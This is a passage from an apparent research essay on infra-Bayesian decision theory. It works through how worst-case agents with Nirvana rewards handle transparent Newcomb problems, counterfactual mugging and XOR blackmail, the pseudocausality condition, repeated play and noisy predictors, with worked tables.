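The two policies that take both boxes on seeing an empty box, π_21 and π_22, are tied again at 0.999. The agent rejects π_11 over a difference of 0.001, which corresponds to the $1,000 in box A. Yet it is indifferent between π_21 and π_22, although their actual losses differ by 0.999.

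Playing many times does not necessarily correct the agent's behavior. Regret here is the gap between the worst case of the agent's policy and the best worst case available. Low regret required one-boxing in the opaque problem, but in the transparent problem π_21 and π_22 both have zero regret, so an agent can learn the hypothesis perfectly and still take either one box or both when it sees a full box.

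Experience doesn't change the agent's estimates either. An agent that follows π_22 finds box B empty every time and collects $1,000, as it expected. An agent that follows π_21 finds the box full every time and does much better than it expected. But its hypothesis allows Omega to make a new prediction in each round, so a thousand full boxes do not rule out an empty one in the next. The agent therefore still plans for an empty box whatever policy it follows, and values π_21 at the same low figure as before.

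### Throwing away the worlds with an empty box

So far the agent has chosen a policy before looking. Suppose it now looks, finds $100 in box B, and reconsiders. This rules out the two environments that caused the problem, which were the ones with an empty box. To check whether the problem goes away, we apply two updating rules to the table above. These calculations are our own.

The obvious rule is to discard every environment that conflicts with what the agent sees, which leaves e_11 and e_21. In both, Omega has predicted that the agent will take only box B. Taking only box B gets the agent $100, while taking both boxes contradicts the prediction and sends the agent to Nirvana. The worst case is therefore $100 for one-boxing and ∞ for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes.

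This is worse than the tie. The agent now strictly prefers the wrong act because it expects an infinite reward. Murphy could always avoid Nirvana in the opaque problem, but he can't here because the agent has discarded the only environments that predict two-boxing on a full box.

Kosoy and Appel have a condition that excludes such cases. For every policy, the agent's hypothesis must leave Murphy at least one option without Nirvana, so that the agent doesn't neglect everything else to chase a reward that never comes. The original four environments meet this condition because every row of the table contains a finite number, but the two that remain after discarding do not.

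If the agent sees an empty box and uses the same rule, it keeps e_12 and e_22. Taking only box B earns $0 in e_12 and leads to Nirvana in e_22, so its worst case is $0. Taking both boxes leads to Nirvana in e_12 and earns $1 in e_22, so its worst case is $1, and the agent takes both. An agent that updates by discarding therefore two-boxes whatever it sees, so its policy is π_22. Omega predicts this and leaves box B empty, so the agent earns $1. Because the agent never sees a full box, it never finds out that two-boxing there would not have led to Nirvana.

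### Why worst-case agents need a different update rule

Discarding causes trouble for worst-case agents even without predictors. Suppose an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Somebody draws a ball. If it is yellow, you win $100 immediately. If it isn't, you learn only that it isn't yellow, and you may bet on red or black, again for $100.

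Before the draw, a worst-case agent compares two plans. If it plans to bet on red, it wins when the ball is red or yellow. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, so its chance of winning is 30/90 and the plan is worth $33.33. If it plans to bet on black, it wins when the ball is black or yellow. There are always 60 such balls, so this plan is worth $66.67, and the agent chooses it.

The agent now learns that the ball isn't yellow. Suppose it updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. If there are n black balls, the probability of red becomes 30/(30 + n), which is at least 1/3, and the probability of black becomes n/(30 + n), which could be zero. The agent therefore values a bet on red at $33.33 and a bet on black at nothing, so it bets on red. It has abandoned its plan after learning something it had already allowed for, and it now follows a policy it had valued at half as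 much as that plan.

The plan to bet on black was good because yellow balls would make up for any shortage of black ones. When the agent conditions on "not yellow", it leaves that compensation out of its calculation, while the infra-Bayesian update keeps it in.

To do so, the theory represents each possibility by a pair (m, b) instead of a plain probability distribution. The first part, m, assigns weights to histories as a distribution does, though the weights need not add up to 1. The second part, b, is a fixed amount of utility called the offset. A policy's value under the pair is its expected utility under m plus b, and Murphy picks the pair for which this total is lowest. Aryal and colleagues give the update in a simple form:

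(m, b) → (m restricted to the observation, b + the utility of what the observation ruled out)

The utility of what the observation ruled out is a sum over the excluded histories. Each history contributes its weight in m times the utility the agent would have got in it. A final step rescales and shifts all the values in the same way, so their order doesn't change.

Suppose again that the urn has n black balls. After "not yellow", m keeps a weight of 30/90 on red and n/90 on black. The offset is the $100 prize times the weight of yellow, or $100 × (60 − n)/90. A bet on red is then worth $100 × (90 − n)/90, which falls to $33.33 when n is 60. A bet on black is worth $100 × n/90 + $100 × (60 − n)/90, which is $66.67 whatever n is. The agent therefore bets on black, as it had planned.

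The rule works only with both parts. Because m keeps its reduced weights, the pair records how strongly each distribution predicted the observation. Without the offset, a distribution that gave the observation a tiny probability would give every option a tiny value, so Murphy would keep choosing it. The offset adds what the agent stood to gain in the cases to which the distribution assigned more probability.

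If the agent has only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect how they compare. The rule then gives the same choices as Bayesian updating, and Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of their agent. With more than one distribution, the offset can differ between them, and it then affects which one is worst. Because the offset depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the excluded cases, two agents with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs.

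### The full box again, with offsets

We now apply this rule to the agent that sees $100 in box B. Suppose it had planned to take both boxes if it saw an empty one, as its two top-ranked policies require. Each environment starts with an offset of zero. The update is linear, so we need to follow only the four environments, not their mixtures.

In e_11 and e_21 the box is certain to be full, so the observation rules nothing out, and these environments keep their full weight and an offset of zero. In e_22 the box is certain to be empty, so no weight remains. But in the history that the observation ruled out, the agent would have taken both boxes, as Omega predicted, and earned $1, so the environment still contributes an offset of $1. In e_12 the agent would have contradicted the prediction by taking both boxes, so the excluded history has infinite value. Murphy will never choose e_12, and Kosoy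 and Appel's version of the rule removes such cases before updating so that no offset is infinite.

| Environment | Weight left | Offset | Take B only | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_11 | 1 | $0 | $100 | ∞ |
| e_21 | 1 | $0 | $100 | ∞ |
| e_22 | 0 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Worst case | | | $1 | $1 |

The agent values each act at $1, so it is indifferent between taking only box B and taking both boxes, even though it can see the $100 and can get at least $100 in every environment where box B is full.

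The row for e_22 causes this result because it gives both acts the same value, $1. A Bayesian who averaged over the environments would add the same constant to both acts, which would not affect the choice. A worst-case agent takes the minimum over the environments, so no act can be worth more than $1 to it, however much the act earns in the world the agent can see. The result would be the same if box B held $1,000,000.

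If the agent had planned to take only box B on seeing an empty box, the ceiling would be lower still. It would have earned $0 in e_12, as predicted, and gone to Nirvana in e_22, so the surviving offset would be $0 and the agent would value both acts at $0. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two acts on seeing a full box, whatever it had planned for an empty one.

### Why consistency preserves the mistake

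Kosoy and Appel designed the rule to give the agent dynamic consistency, which means that a plan the agent endorses before an observation is one it still endorses afterwards. More precisely, take two policies that differ only in what they do after a certain observation. If the agent prefers one of them beforehand, it will prefer the same one after making the observation, and if it was indifferent beforehand, it will be indifferent afterwards. The theorem holds because the two valuations are related by:

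value before = s × value after + c

Here s is a positive number and c is a constant, and both are the same for every way of continuing after the observation.

π_21 and π_22 are such a pair, since they differ only in what they do on a full box. The agent valued both at $1 before looking. Dynamic consistency therefore implies that it must be indifferent between one-boxing and two-boxing when it sees the full box, and we could have predicted the tie in the last table without calculating any offsets.

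In the urn problem, this property protects the agent, because its original plan was the better one and the update stops it from switching to a worse one. In the transparent problem, the agent's original valuation was wrong, and the update preserves the error. A full box shows that Omega did not predict that the agent would take both boxes on seeing a full one, which should be very informative. But the agent cannot use that fact to rank one-boxing above two-boxing, because that would contradict its earlier ranking. Any repair has to change how the agent values policies before it looks in the boxes.

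Dynamic consistency has one benefit here. An agent that happened to settle on π_21 has no reason to abandon it when it sees the money, so it can take box B alone and collect $100. An agent that discards environments would abandon the same plan to pursue Nirvana. Omega would foresee this and leave the box empty.

Economists studied this conflict between updating and planning before infra-Bayesianism existed. One of Leonard Savage's axioms for rational preference, the sure-thing principle, requires that a choice between two options not depend on outcomes they have in common. Worst-case agents violate it. When betting on the urn, the agent prefers black to red if yellow also wins $100, but red to black if yellow wins nothing, even though yellow pays the same under both bets in each case. Wang (2003) describes Epstein and Le Breton's result that someone who drops this principle, keeps Savage's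 other axioms and insists on dynamic consistency must still update as a Bayesian.

To stay consistent, an agent with Knightian uncertainty therefore has to give up something more. Kosoy and Appel's agent gives up the principle that it should ignore what would have happened in cases it knows did not occur. That is reasonable in the urn example, where the forgone yellow prize explains why the plan was a good one. It looks much less reasonable when the excluded case is an empty box that a perfect predictor would never have left for an agent with π_21.

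Wang also reports a result by Gilboa and Schmeidler on Choquet expected utility, a related theory in which the weights an agent gives to events need not add up as probabilities do. Under the kind of update they considered, the agent's preferences keep that form after an observation only if the agent treats the event that did not happen as if it would have brought either the highest possible payoff or the lowest.

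Neither assumption would make the agent prefer one-boxing. If it credits the empty-box environments with the highest possible payoff, Murphy ignores them, as if they had been discarded, and the agent two-boxes. If it credits them with the lowest payoff, $0, both acts have a worst case of $0 and the agent is indifferent again. For the agent to prefer one-boxing, the offset for the empty box would have to be above $100, so that the full-box environments determined the worst case of one-boxing, and two-boxing would have to be worth less than $100 in at least one remaining environment. No offset can meet both requirements, because two-boxing leads to Nirvana whenever the box is full.

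## Which prediction problems cause the failure, and which do not?

In the full-box version, Omega can mistake π_21 for π_22 and leave box B empty, and the agent then cannot expose the mistake. Not every problem with a perfect predictor has this feature, and the worst-case agent chooses the best policy in most of the well-known ones. Infra-Bayesians use a condition called pseudocausality to identify the problems where the agent's reasoning is reliable.

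### The condition

A problem is pseudocausal if no worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that the worse policy never reaches. Brittany Gelb, a later contributor to infra-Bayesianism, gave the version we use here. It compares two sets of histories, where a history records what the agent saw, what it did and what it received:

- H(π) contains every history that has a positive probability when the agent follows π and Omega predicts this correctly.
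- C(π) contains every history in which the agent always acts as π prescribes for what it has seen, whether or not that history could really happen.

A problem is pseudocausal if it has at least one optimal policy π* for which the following holds for every policy π:

If H(π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

We say that π can pass for π* when H(π) ⊆ C(π*). Anyone watching an agent with policy π would then see it do only what an agent with policy π* would have done in its place.

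The full-box version has two optimal policies, π_11 and π_21, and only one of them needs to meet the condition. An agent with π_22 always finds box B empty, takes both boxes and gets $1. An agent with π_21 would also take both boxes if it found box B empty, so π_22 can pass for π_21. But π_22 is not optimal, so π_21 does not meet the condition.

π_11 doesn't meet it either. An agent with π_12 finds box B empty, takes only that box and gets nothing. An agent with π_11 would do the same with an empty box, so π_12 can pass for π_11. There are no other optimal policies to try, so the full-box version is not pseudocausal.

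The opaque Newcomb problem does not cause the failure. The only policy worse than taking one box is taking both, and an agent that takes both takes an action that a one-boxer never takes.

### Why the condition protects the agent

Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy π*, and Murphy chooses the environment in which Omega has predicted some other policy π. There are two possibilities.

If π cannot pass for π*, the agent has some chance of reaching a situation where it acts against the prediction. With an infinite Nirvana reward, even a tiny chance of this makes the agent's expected utility infinite, so Murphy avoids that environment. If π can pass for π*, the agent does exactly what Omega predicted in every situation it might reach, so it gets what an agent with π would have got.

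The worst case for π* is therefore the lowest amount earned by any policy that can pass for it. In a pseudocausal problem, we can choose π* so that all those policies are optimal, and the agent then values π* correctly. It cannot overvalue any other policy, because Murphy can always let Omega predict correctly. Every suboptimal policy therefore ranks below π*, so the agent chooses an optimal one.

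If a problem is not pseudocausal, the agent undervalues every optimal policy. It can still choose well if it undervalues the alternatives even more. In the full-box version the result is a tie, but Kosoy notes that in some variants the agent strictly prefers a worse policy.

For example, suppose the agent can walk away with $5 before it looks at the boxes, and Omega predicts whether it will. Walking away contradicts every prediction except the correct one, so the agent values it at $5. The agent still values π_21 at $1, because Omega might have mistaken π_21 for π_22. The agent therefore walks away with $5, although it would have earned $100 by staying and following π_21.

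### The empty-box version

In the empty-box version, a perfect Omega leaves box B empty for agents that would take both boxes if they saw it empty, and fills it for all others. Box B is therefore full in e_11 and e_12 and empty in e_21 and e_22. We complete the table as we did for the full-box version.

| Policy | e_11 (B full) | e_12 (B full) | e_21 (B empty) | e_22 (B empty) | Worst case | Actual earnings |
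|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_11 | $100 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | $100 | $100 |
| π_12 | ∞ | $101 | ∞ | ∞ | $101 | $101 |
| π_21 | $100 | ∞ | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| π_22 | ∞ | $101 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The agent now values all four policies correctly. It chooses π_12, the best one, and earns $101. A causal agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, so Omega would leave box B empty and the causal agent would earn $1.

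π_12 is safe because every wrong prediction about it leads to a situation where the agent's action contradicts the prediction. Suppose Murphy has Omega predict that the agent would take both boxes on seeing box B empty, so Omega leaves the box empty. The agent then sees the empty box and takes only that one, which contradicts the prediction. If Murphy instead has Omega predict π_11, Omega fills the box, but the agent takes both boxes and contradicts that prediction too.

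The condition gives the same answer. An agent with π_11 takes only box B when it is full, and an agent with π_21 or π_22 takes both boxes when B is empty. An agent with π_12 would do neither, so no worse policy can be mistaken for π_12.

A perfect predictor and visible boxes are therefore not enough to cause the failure. Mistakes that the agent cannot expose are not enough either, since the table above has four of them, as many as the table for the full-box version. Omega can confuse π_21 with π_22 in either direction without affecting the payoff, and it can mistake π_21 for π_11 or π_22 for π_12. The last two mistakes raise the agent's payoff from $1 to $100 or $101, so Murphy would not choose them. In the full-box version, the corresponding mistakes lower the payoff of the two best policies.

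Appel explains the difference by what the agent gives up and what it gets in return. In the empty-box version, the best policy makes a bad situation worse by leaving a dollar behind if box B is empty. Because the agent would do this, it never finds the box empty. If Murphy tries to put the agent in that situation anyway, the agent can carry out its plan and prove the prediction wrong.

In the full-box version, the best policy is to leave a dollar behind on finding $100 in box B, which makes a good situation worse. The agent gets to see the $100 because it would leave the dollar. If Murphy keeps the agent out of that situation, the agent cannot carry out its plan. Appel concludes that perfect predictors cause trouble only when the agent must accept a loss in a good situation to make that situation possible.

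### Blackmail and mugging

Chance can also let the agent expose a mistake. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads.

An agent that would pay the $100 gains (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing. Causal and evidential agents both refuse, because when the predictor asks, they know the coin landed heads and paying would cost them $100 for nothing in return.

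Gelb's calculation uses losses, with vanished probability in place of Nirvana. The loss falls linearly from 1 for losing $100 to 0 for gaining $10,000, so leaving with nothing has a loss of about 0.990.

| Policy | Expected loss if predicted to pay | Expected loss if predicted to refuse | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.990 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

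When the prediction is wrong, the agent contradicts it on heads, so only the tails half of the probability contributes to the loss. The agent compares 0.5 with 0.990 and pays.

Suppose the predictor wrongly expects the agent to refuse, and the coin lands tails. The agent gets nothing and cannot show that it would have paid. An agent with π_21 that finds box B empty is in the same position. But here Murphy has to choose the prediction before the coin lands. He cannot make the mistake occur only on tails, so the agent always has a 50% chance of exposing it.

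The condition accounts for this because it covers every history a policy might produce. An agent that refuses has two possible histories, one for heads and one for tails. An agent that pays would act the same way in the tails history but differently in the heads history, so the heads history distinguishes refusing from paying.

XOR blackmail meets the condition for the same reason, and the worst-case agent correctly refuses to pay. The blackmailer's letter reaches 99% of owners who would pay and 1% of those who would refuse. Both kinds of owner sometimes get the letter and respond to it differently, so their policies can be distinguished.

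More generally, a problem is pseudocausal if every situation the agent might face has a positive probability under every policy. Any two different policies then have some chance of leading to different actions. The full-box version with a perfect Omega doesn't meet this condition, because agents with π_12 and π_22 have no chance of seeing a full box.

Kosoy gives another example that meets this requirement. Omega tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise.

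The best policies are pressing A on both results or pressing B on both. A causal or evidential agent that thinks it equally likely to press any button on the other result gives A and B each a one-in-three chance of paying $4, so it values each at $1.33 and presses C. The worst-case agent evaluates complete policies. If its policy is "A on both", any wrong prediction has at least a 50% chance of being exposed, so with an infinite Nirvana reward it values that policy at the full $4.

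The table below compares the theories' recommendations in the problems Gelb considered, assuming a perfect predictor. For the two transparent problems, it gives the whole policy.

| Problem | Pseudocausal? | Best policy | Causal | Evidential | Worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque Newcomb | yes | B only | both | B only | B only |
| XOR blackmail | yes | refuse | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | yes | pay | refuse | refuse | pay |
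| Empty-box version | yes | π_12 | π_22 | undefined | π_12 |
| Full-box version | no | π_11 or π_21 | π_22 | undefined | π_21 or π_22 |

The evidential entries for the transparent problems are undefined because the agent would have to condition on events with probability zero. Of the three agents, only the worst-case agent finds the best policy in all four pseudocausal problems.

### An earlier condition on beliefs

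Before Gelb defined pseudocausality for problems, Appel had defined it for an agent's beliefs. For each policy π, let Θ(π) be the set of distributions over histories that the agent considers possible if it follows π, leaving out any that include Nirvana. (The full theory also allows the more general objects that the agent needs for updating.) Appel's condition applies to every pair of policies π and π′, and to every distribution m:

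If m is in Θ(π), and every history with positive probability under m is in C(π′), then m is in Θ(π′).

In other words, if the agent allows a distribution m under one policy, it must also allow m under any other policy compatible with m. Two such policies differ only in situations that have probability zero under m, so switching between them makes no difference if the world responds only to what the agent actually does.

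The correct beliefs about the full-box version violate this condition. If the agent knew exactly what Omega would do, Θ(π_21) would contain only the certainty of finding a full box and getting $100, and Θ(π_22) only the certainty of finding an empty box, taking both and getting $1. But the second outcome is also compatible with π_21, so Appel's condition requires the agent to add it to Θ(π_21). The worst case for π_21 then drops to $1, and the two policies tie again.

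The hard-coded environments produce the same result because they always give beliefs that satisfy Appel's condition. Each environment fixes Omega's prediction and then responds only to the agent's acts. Appel later proved that the condition holds for the beliefs generated by any well-behaved model that starts in a state chosen without regard to the agent's policy and then changes only in response to the agent's acts. Replacing the four environments with others of the same kind would therefore not help, since no such set can express the correct beliefs about the full-box version.

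Gelb's condition is weaker than Appel's. Suppose the correct beliefs about a problem satisfy Appel's condition, and some policy π can pass for an optimal policy π*. Then the true distribution for π is in Θ(π*), which contains only the true distribution for π*. The two policies therefore lead to the same results, so π is also optimal, as Gelb's condition requires.

The reverse is not true, as the empty-box version shows. An agent with π_11 finds box B full and takes only that box. An agent with π_21 would also take only box B if it were full, but it finds the box empty. Appel's condition therefore requires the agent to add the $100 outcome to Θ(π_21), where it does not belong. For the same reason, the agent must add the $101 outcome to Θ(π_22).

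These additions make the agent's beliefs less accurate but don't affect its choice. Both policies actually earn $1, so Murphy never picks an outcome that pays $100 or more. Appel's condition rules out all such inaccuracies, while Gelb's rules out only those that would make the best policy look worse than it is.

Whether the agent fails can depend on the payoffs as well as the rule for filling the box, because Gelb's condition depends on which policy is best. Suppose we keep the empty-box rule but add a $200 bonus for anyone who finds box B empty and takes both boxes. The best policies are now π_21 and π_22, which earn $201. But π_11 can pass for π_21 and π_12 can pass for π_22, and both earn less, so the problem is no longer pseudocausal. The agent values π_21 at $100 and both π_22 and π_12 at $101, so it is indifferent between π_22, which earns $201, and π_12, which earns $101.

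Kosoy has since called Gelb's condition "stability" and kept "pseudocausality" for the stricter condition, which doesn't depend on payoffs. We use "pseudocausality" for Gelb's condition throughout. Under either definition, opaque Newcomb, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging are pseudocausal and the full-box version is not. The two definitions differ only on the empty-box version.

### What happens when the problem repeats

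The argument that pseudocausality protects the agent depends on an infinite Nirvana reward. If vanishing probability is used instead, a contradiction is worth only as much as the best ordinary outcome, so a small chance of contradiction may not be enough to deter Murphy. Gelb proved that the protection still holds if the agent faces the same problem repeatedly and cares enough about later rounds.

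Omega makes a new prediction in each round. The agent's total loss is a weighted average of its losses in the individual rounds:

L_γ = (1 − γ)(L_0 + γL_1 + γ²L_2 + …)

Here L_k is the loss in round k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the agent cares about distant rounds nearly as much as about the current one. Let R_γ(π) be the expected total loss of policy π when Omega always predicts correctly, and W_γ(π) the highest expected total loss that Murphy can arrange. Gelb's theorem concerns pseudocausal problems:

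lim_{γ→1} | min_π W_γ(π) − min_π R_γ(π) | = 0

As discounting vanishes, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee against Murphy approaches the lowest loss possible in the real problem. The theorem also shows that if we pick a policy for each γ and the policies' worst-case losses approach the minimum, their real losses approach the real minimum.

One half of the proof shows that the agent can't guarantee a loss lower than L*, the lowest real loss in a single round. Murphy can always let Omega predict correctly, so a policy's worst-case loss is never below its real loss.

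For the other half, suppose the agent follows π* in every round, where π* is an optimal policy that meets the condition. Murphy has to use a wrong prediction to raise the loss in any round above L*. Pseudocausality gives the agent some chance of contradicting any prediction this harmful, so some of the probability vanishes. There are finitely many predictions, so the largest share of probability that can survive a harmful one, r, is less than 1.

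After m harmful rounds, at most r^m of the probability remains. Since losses never exceed 1, the expected total loss can't exceed r^m. If Murphy uses many harmful predictions, almost all the probability vanishes and the loss is close to zero. If he uses only a few, they hardly affect the weighted average when γ is close to 1. Either way, he can't keep the total loss much above L*.

The proof doesn't work for the full-box version because Omega can mistake π_21 for π_22 without any probability vanishing. The share of probability that survives is then 1, so Murphy can make Omega repeat the mistake in every round without reducing it.

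### A mugging with a biased coin

Repetition matters because a single round may rarely test the prediction, as happens if the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads only 1% of the time (the figures here are our own). Paying is then an excellent policy, with a real expected loss of 0.01. But if Murphy has the predictor expect a refusal, the agent contradicts the prediction only on heads, so only 1% of the probability vanishes. In the other 99% of cases the agent gets nothing, for an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.990 = 0.980.

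In a single round the agent still pays, but only by a narrow margin, because it assigns paying a loss of 0.980 and refusing has a worst-case loss of 0.990. The correct loss for paying is 0.01. If the agent could take $5,000 for certain instead of playing, a loss of 0.495, it would do so, although playing and paying earns $9,899 on average. The problem is still pseudocausal, so pseudocausality does not guarantee the right choice in a single round when contradictions have only a finite value.

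Murphy does worse if the problem repeats. Suppose all rounds count equally and Murphy must decide in advance how many to mispredict. If the agent always pays, Murphy's best choices are roughly as follows.

| Rounds | Rounds Murphy mispredicts | Highest expected loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 0.040 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.010 |

Each misprediction removes 1% of the remaining probability, along with all the losses Murphy could have inflicted with it in other rounds. Over 100 rounds, mispredicting nearly every time is still his best option, but the agent already prefers playing to taking $5,000 each round. Over 10,000 rounds, even one misprediction forfeits more than it gains him, so he lets the predictor be right every time, and the agent assigns the correct value to paying.

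With an infinite Nirvana reward, the agent would have correctly valued paying from the first round. But its choice could depend on whether some event had probability zero or one in a trillion, since only the second would give it a chance of Nirvana. Kosoy thinks such abrupt changes are incompatible with learning, because a learner can never establish that a probability is exactly zero. Kosoy considers the need for repetition a small drawback by comparison, since an agent needs repeated experience to learn anyway.

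### What the theorem leaves out

Gelb's theorem describes a limit but doesn't specify how quickly the agent approaches it. The speed depends on how much probability remains after a harmful misprediction. With the fair coin, each misprediction removes half of the probability, and the agent assigns the correct value to paying even in one round. Reaching the correct value takes thousands of rounds with the biased coin, and would take far longer with a coin that landed heads once in a million tosses. Kosoy makes the same observation about problems that barely meet the condition.

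The theorem also concerns the weighted average over all rounds, not the agent's behavior in any single round. As γ approaches 1, the weight of any fixed number of rounds approaches zero. A policy could therefore do badly in the first thousand rounds and still be optimal in the limit.

The theorem also does not show how an agent would discover which problem it faces. It compares the best policy in the worst-case model with the best policy in the real problem, so it assumes that the agent has the right model. An agent that starts with several hypotheses also needs a way to find the right one without doing itself lasting harm. Kosoy and Appel show separately that if a single policy can learn every hypothesis in a collection, then an agent that gives each hypothesis some prior weight and plans optimally will learn them too. This result does not establish whether a particular collection is learnable.

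Finally, in Gelb's model, Omega predicts only what the agent would do in the current round. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an Omega that fills box B today only if the agent will one-box in every future round. Appel's framework also excludes that case, because it requires that changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. But it allows an Omega that looks a fixed number of rounds ahead, such as one that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in the next 100 rounds.

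## Does the failure disappear if the predictor sometimes errs?

If Omega has any chance of filling box B by mistake, and contradicting a prediction earns an infinite reward, the worst-case agent chooses π_21 and values it correctly. With a finite reward, the agent can remain indifferent between π_21 and π_22 in a single round, and may need thousands of rounds to value π_21 correctly.

### An Omega that slips

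Suppose Omega still predicts the agent's policy, but with probability ε it leaves box B empty when it meant to fill it, or fills it when it meant to leave it empty. The prediction in environment e_ij is still π_ij, and the agent still reaches Nirvana by acting contrary to it. A wrongly filled box does not by itself contradict the prediction.

If the prediction is correct, the policies earn the following amounts on average.

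| Policy | Average earnings | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| π_11 | 100(1 − ε) | $99.00 |
| π_12 | 101ε | $1.01 |
| π_21 | 100(1 − ε) + ε | $99.01 |
| π_22 | (1 − ε) + 101ε | $2.00 |

With a perfect Omega, Murphy could hold π_21 down to $1 by choosing e_22, where box B was always empty. Now box B is full in e_22 with probability ε. An agent with π_21 then takes only box B, although Omega predicted that it would take both, and goes to Nirvana. If Nirvana is infinite, the expected utility of π_21 in e_22 is:

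(1 − ε) × 1 + ε × ∞ = ∞

The same happens with every other wrong prediction. In each environment, the agent has some chance of seeing an empty box and some chance of seeing a full one, and any two policies differ in at least one of these two cases. Murphy therefore has to let Omega predict correctly, so the agent values each policy at what it actually earns.

The agent prefers π_21 to π_22 when:

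100 − 99ε > 1 + 100ε

This holds for any ε below 99/199, or about 0.497, so the agent would choose correctly even if Omega predicted only slightly better than chance. Appel's example of a noisy Omega assumes an error rate of at most 0.01, which is far below that threshold.

However, mistakes help only if Omega sometimes fills box B by mistake. If Omega's only mistake were sometimes leaving the box empty, the box would always be empty in e_22, so an agent with π_21 could never expose the wrong prediction, and the two policies would tie at $1 again.

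The repair also requires ε to be above zero, however slightly. The agent values π_21 at almost $100 if ε is one in a trillion, but at $1 if ε is zero. The agent also needs to know a positive lower bound on ε. If it believes only that ε is positive but possibly as small as you like, the tie returns, because the theory requires a set of environments to include any limit that its members approach. Here that limit is an Omega that never errs, and Murphy can choose it.

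### What the agent does when it sees the money

With a perfect Omega, the agent remained indifferent even when it saw $100 in box B. We can repeat that calculation for ε = 0.01, again assuming the agent planned to take both boxes if it saw box B empty.

In e_11 and e_12, Omega predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing it empty. The agent's plan contradicts this, so both environments have an infinite offset and Murphy ignores them. The other two give these values:

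| Environment | Weight left | Offset | Take B only | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_21 | 0.99 | $0.01 | $99.01 | ∞ |
| e_22 | 0.01 | $0.99 | ∞ | $2.00 |
| Worst case | | | $99.01 | $2.00 |

The agent takes only box B. The two values are the ones it gave π_21 and π_22 before looking, as dynamic consistency requires.

An agent that applies Bayes' rule separately in each environment still chooses wrongly. Every environment allows for a full box, so the agent keeps all four and treats the full box as certain in each. Taking only box B earns $100 in environments where Omega predicted that choice, and taking both boxes earns $101 where Omega predicted that. Either choice leads to Nirvana in environments where Omega predicted the other. The worst cases are $100 and $101, so the agent takes both boxes.

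The agent also takes both boxes when it sees an empty box, because $1 is more than $0. Its policy is therefore π_22, which earns $2.00 on average. The agent goes wrong because it ignores how likely its observation was in each environment. A full box was 99 times as likely if Omega had predicted one-boxing on a full box, but Murphy can still choose the other prediction without penalty. Noise therefore helps only an agent whose update rule tracks these likelihoods.

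### How large must Nirvana be?

Suppose contradicting a prediction earns a finite amount N instead of an infinite one. The calculations in this part are our own and use ε = 0.01.

If the agent follows π_21 and Murphy chooses e_22, box B is empty 99% of the time and the agent gets $1. The other 1% of the time it sees a full box, takes only that one, and gets N. The expected value is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × N = 0.99 + 0.01N

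If the agent follows π_22, Murphy's best choice is to let Omega predict correctly. The box is then empty 99% of the time, and the agent again gets $1. The other 1% of the time, the box is full by mistake, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $101. The policy is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $101 = $2.00.

The two values differ only in what the agent gets from the box that Omega filled by mistake. They are therefore equal for any ε when N, the value of proving Omega wrong, is 101, the largest payoff in the problem. In that case, making Omega noisy does not break the tie.

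| N | Value given to π_21 | Value given to π_22 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | $2.00 | $2.00 | tie |
| 200 | $2.99 | $2.00 | π_21 |
| 1,000 | $10.99 | $2.00 | π_21 |
| 9,802 or more | $99.01 | $2.00 | π_21 |

The agent chooses correctly among the four policies for any N above 101. But it undervalues π_21 until N reaches 9,802, when the value in e_22 rises to the $99.01 that the policy actually earns. Beyond that point, Murphy does better by letting Omega predict correctly, so raising N further has no effect.

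An agent that picks the best policy but undervalues it can still choose badly when it has alternatives to playing. With N = 200, the agent would give up the game for a certain $5, although it could earn $99.01 on average by playing. It would keep playing only if N were above 401.

A narrow lead can also disappear when the agent considers other hypotheses. Suppose N is 102, so that π_21 is worth $2.01 and π_22 is worth $2.00. As before, the agent gives 1% of its prior weight to the hypothesis that somebody always fills box B. Then π_21 is worth 0.99 × 2.01 + 0.01 × 100 = $2.9899, and π_22 is worth 0.99 × 2.00 + 0.01 × 101 = $2.9900, so the agent chooses π_22 by a margin of a hundredth of a cent.

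For other error rates, the agent values π_21 correctly when:

N ≥ 99/ε − 98

At ε = 0.001, N has to be at least 98,902. When Omega is more reliable, the agent has fewer chances to expose its mistakes, so the reward for exposing them has to be larger. No finite N is large enough for all error rates.

### The general trade-off

Appel found a general condition for when Nirvana is large enough. Suppose Omega predicts π, but the agent follows π′. Let p be the probability that the agent contradicts the prediction. Let D be the distance between what really happens under π and what really happens under π′, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Finally, let x be the largest ordinary payoff divided by the value of Nirvana, with payoffs measured from zero. The condition is:

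p ≥ xD

If this holds for every pair of policies, Murphy cannot lower the value of any policy by having Omega mispredict it. So if a misprediction greatly changes what happens, the agent must have a good chance of exposing it, unless Nirvana is worth far more than anything else.

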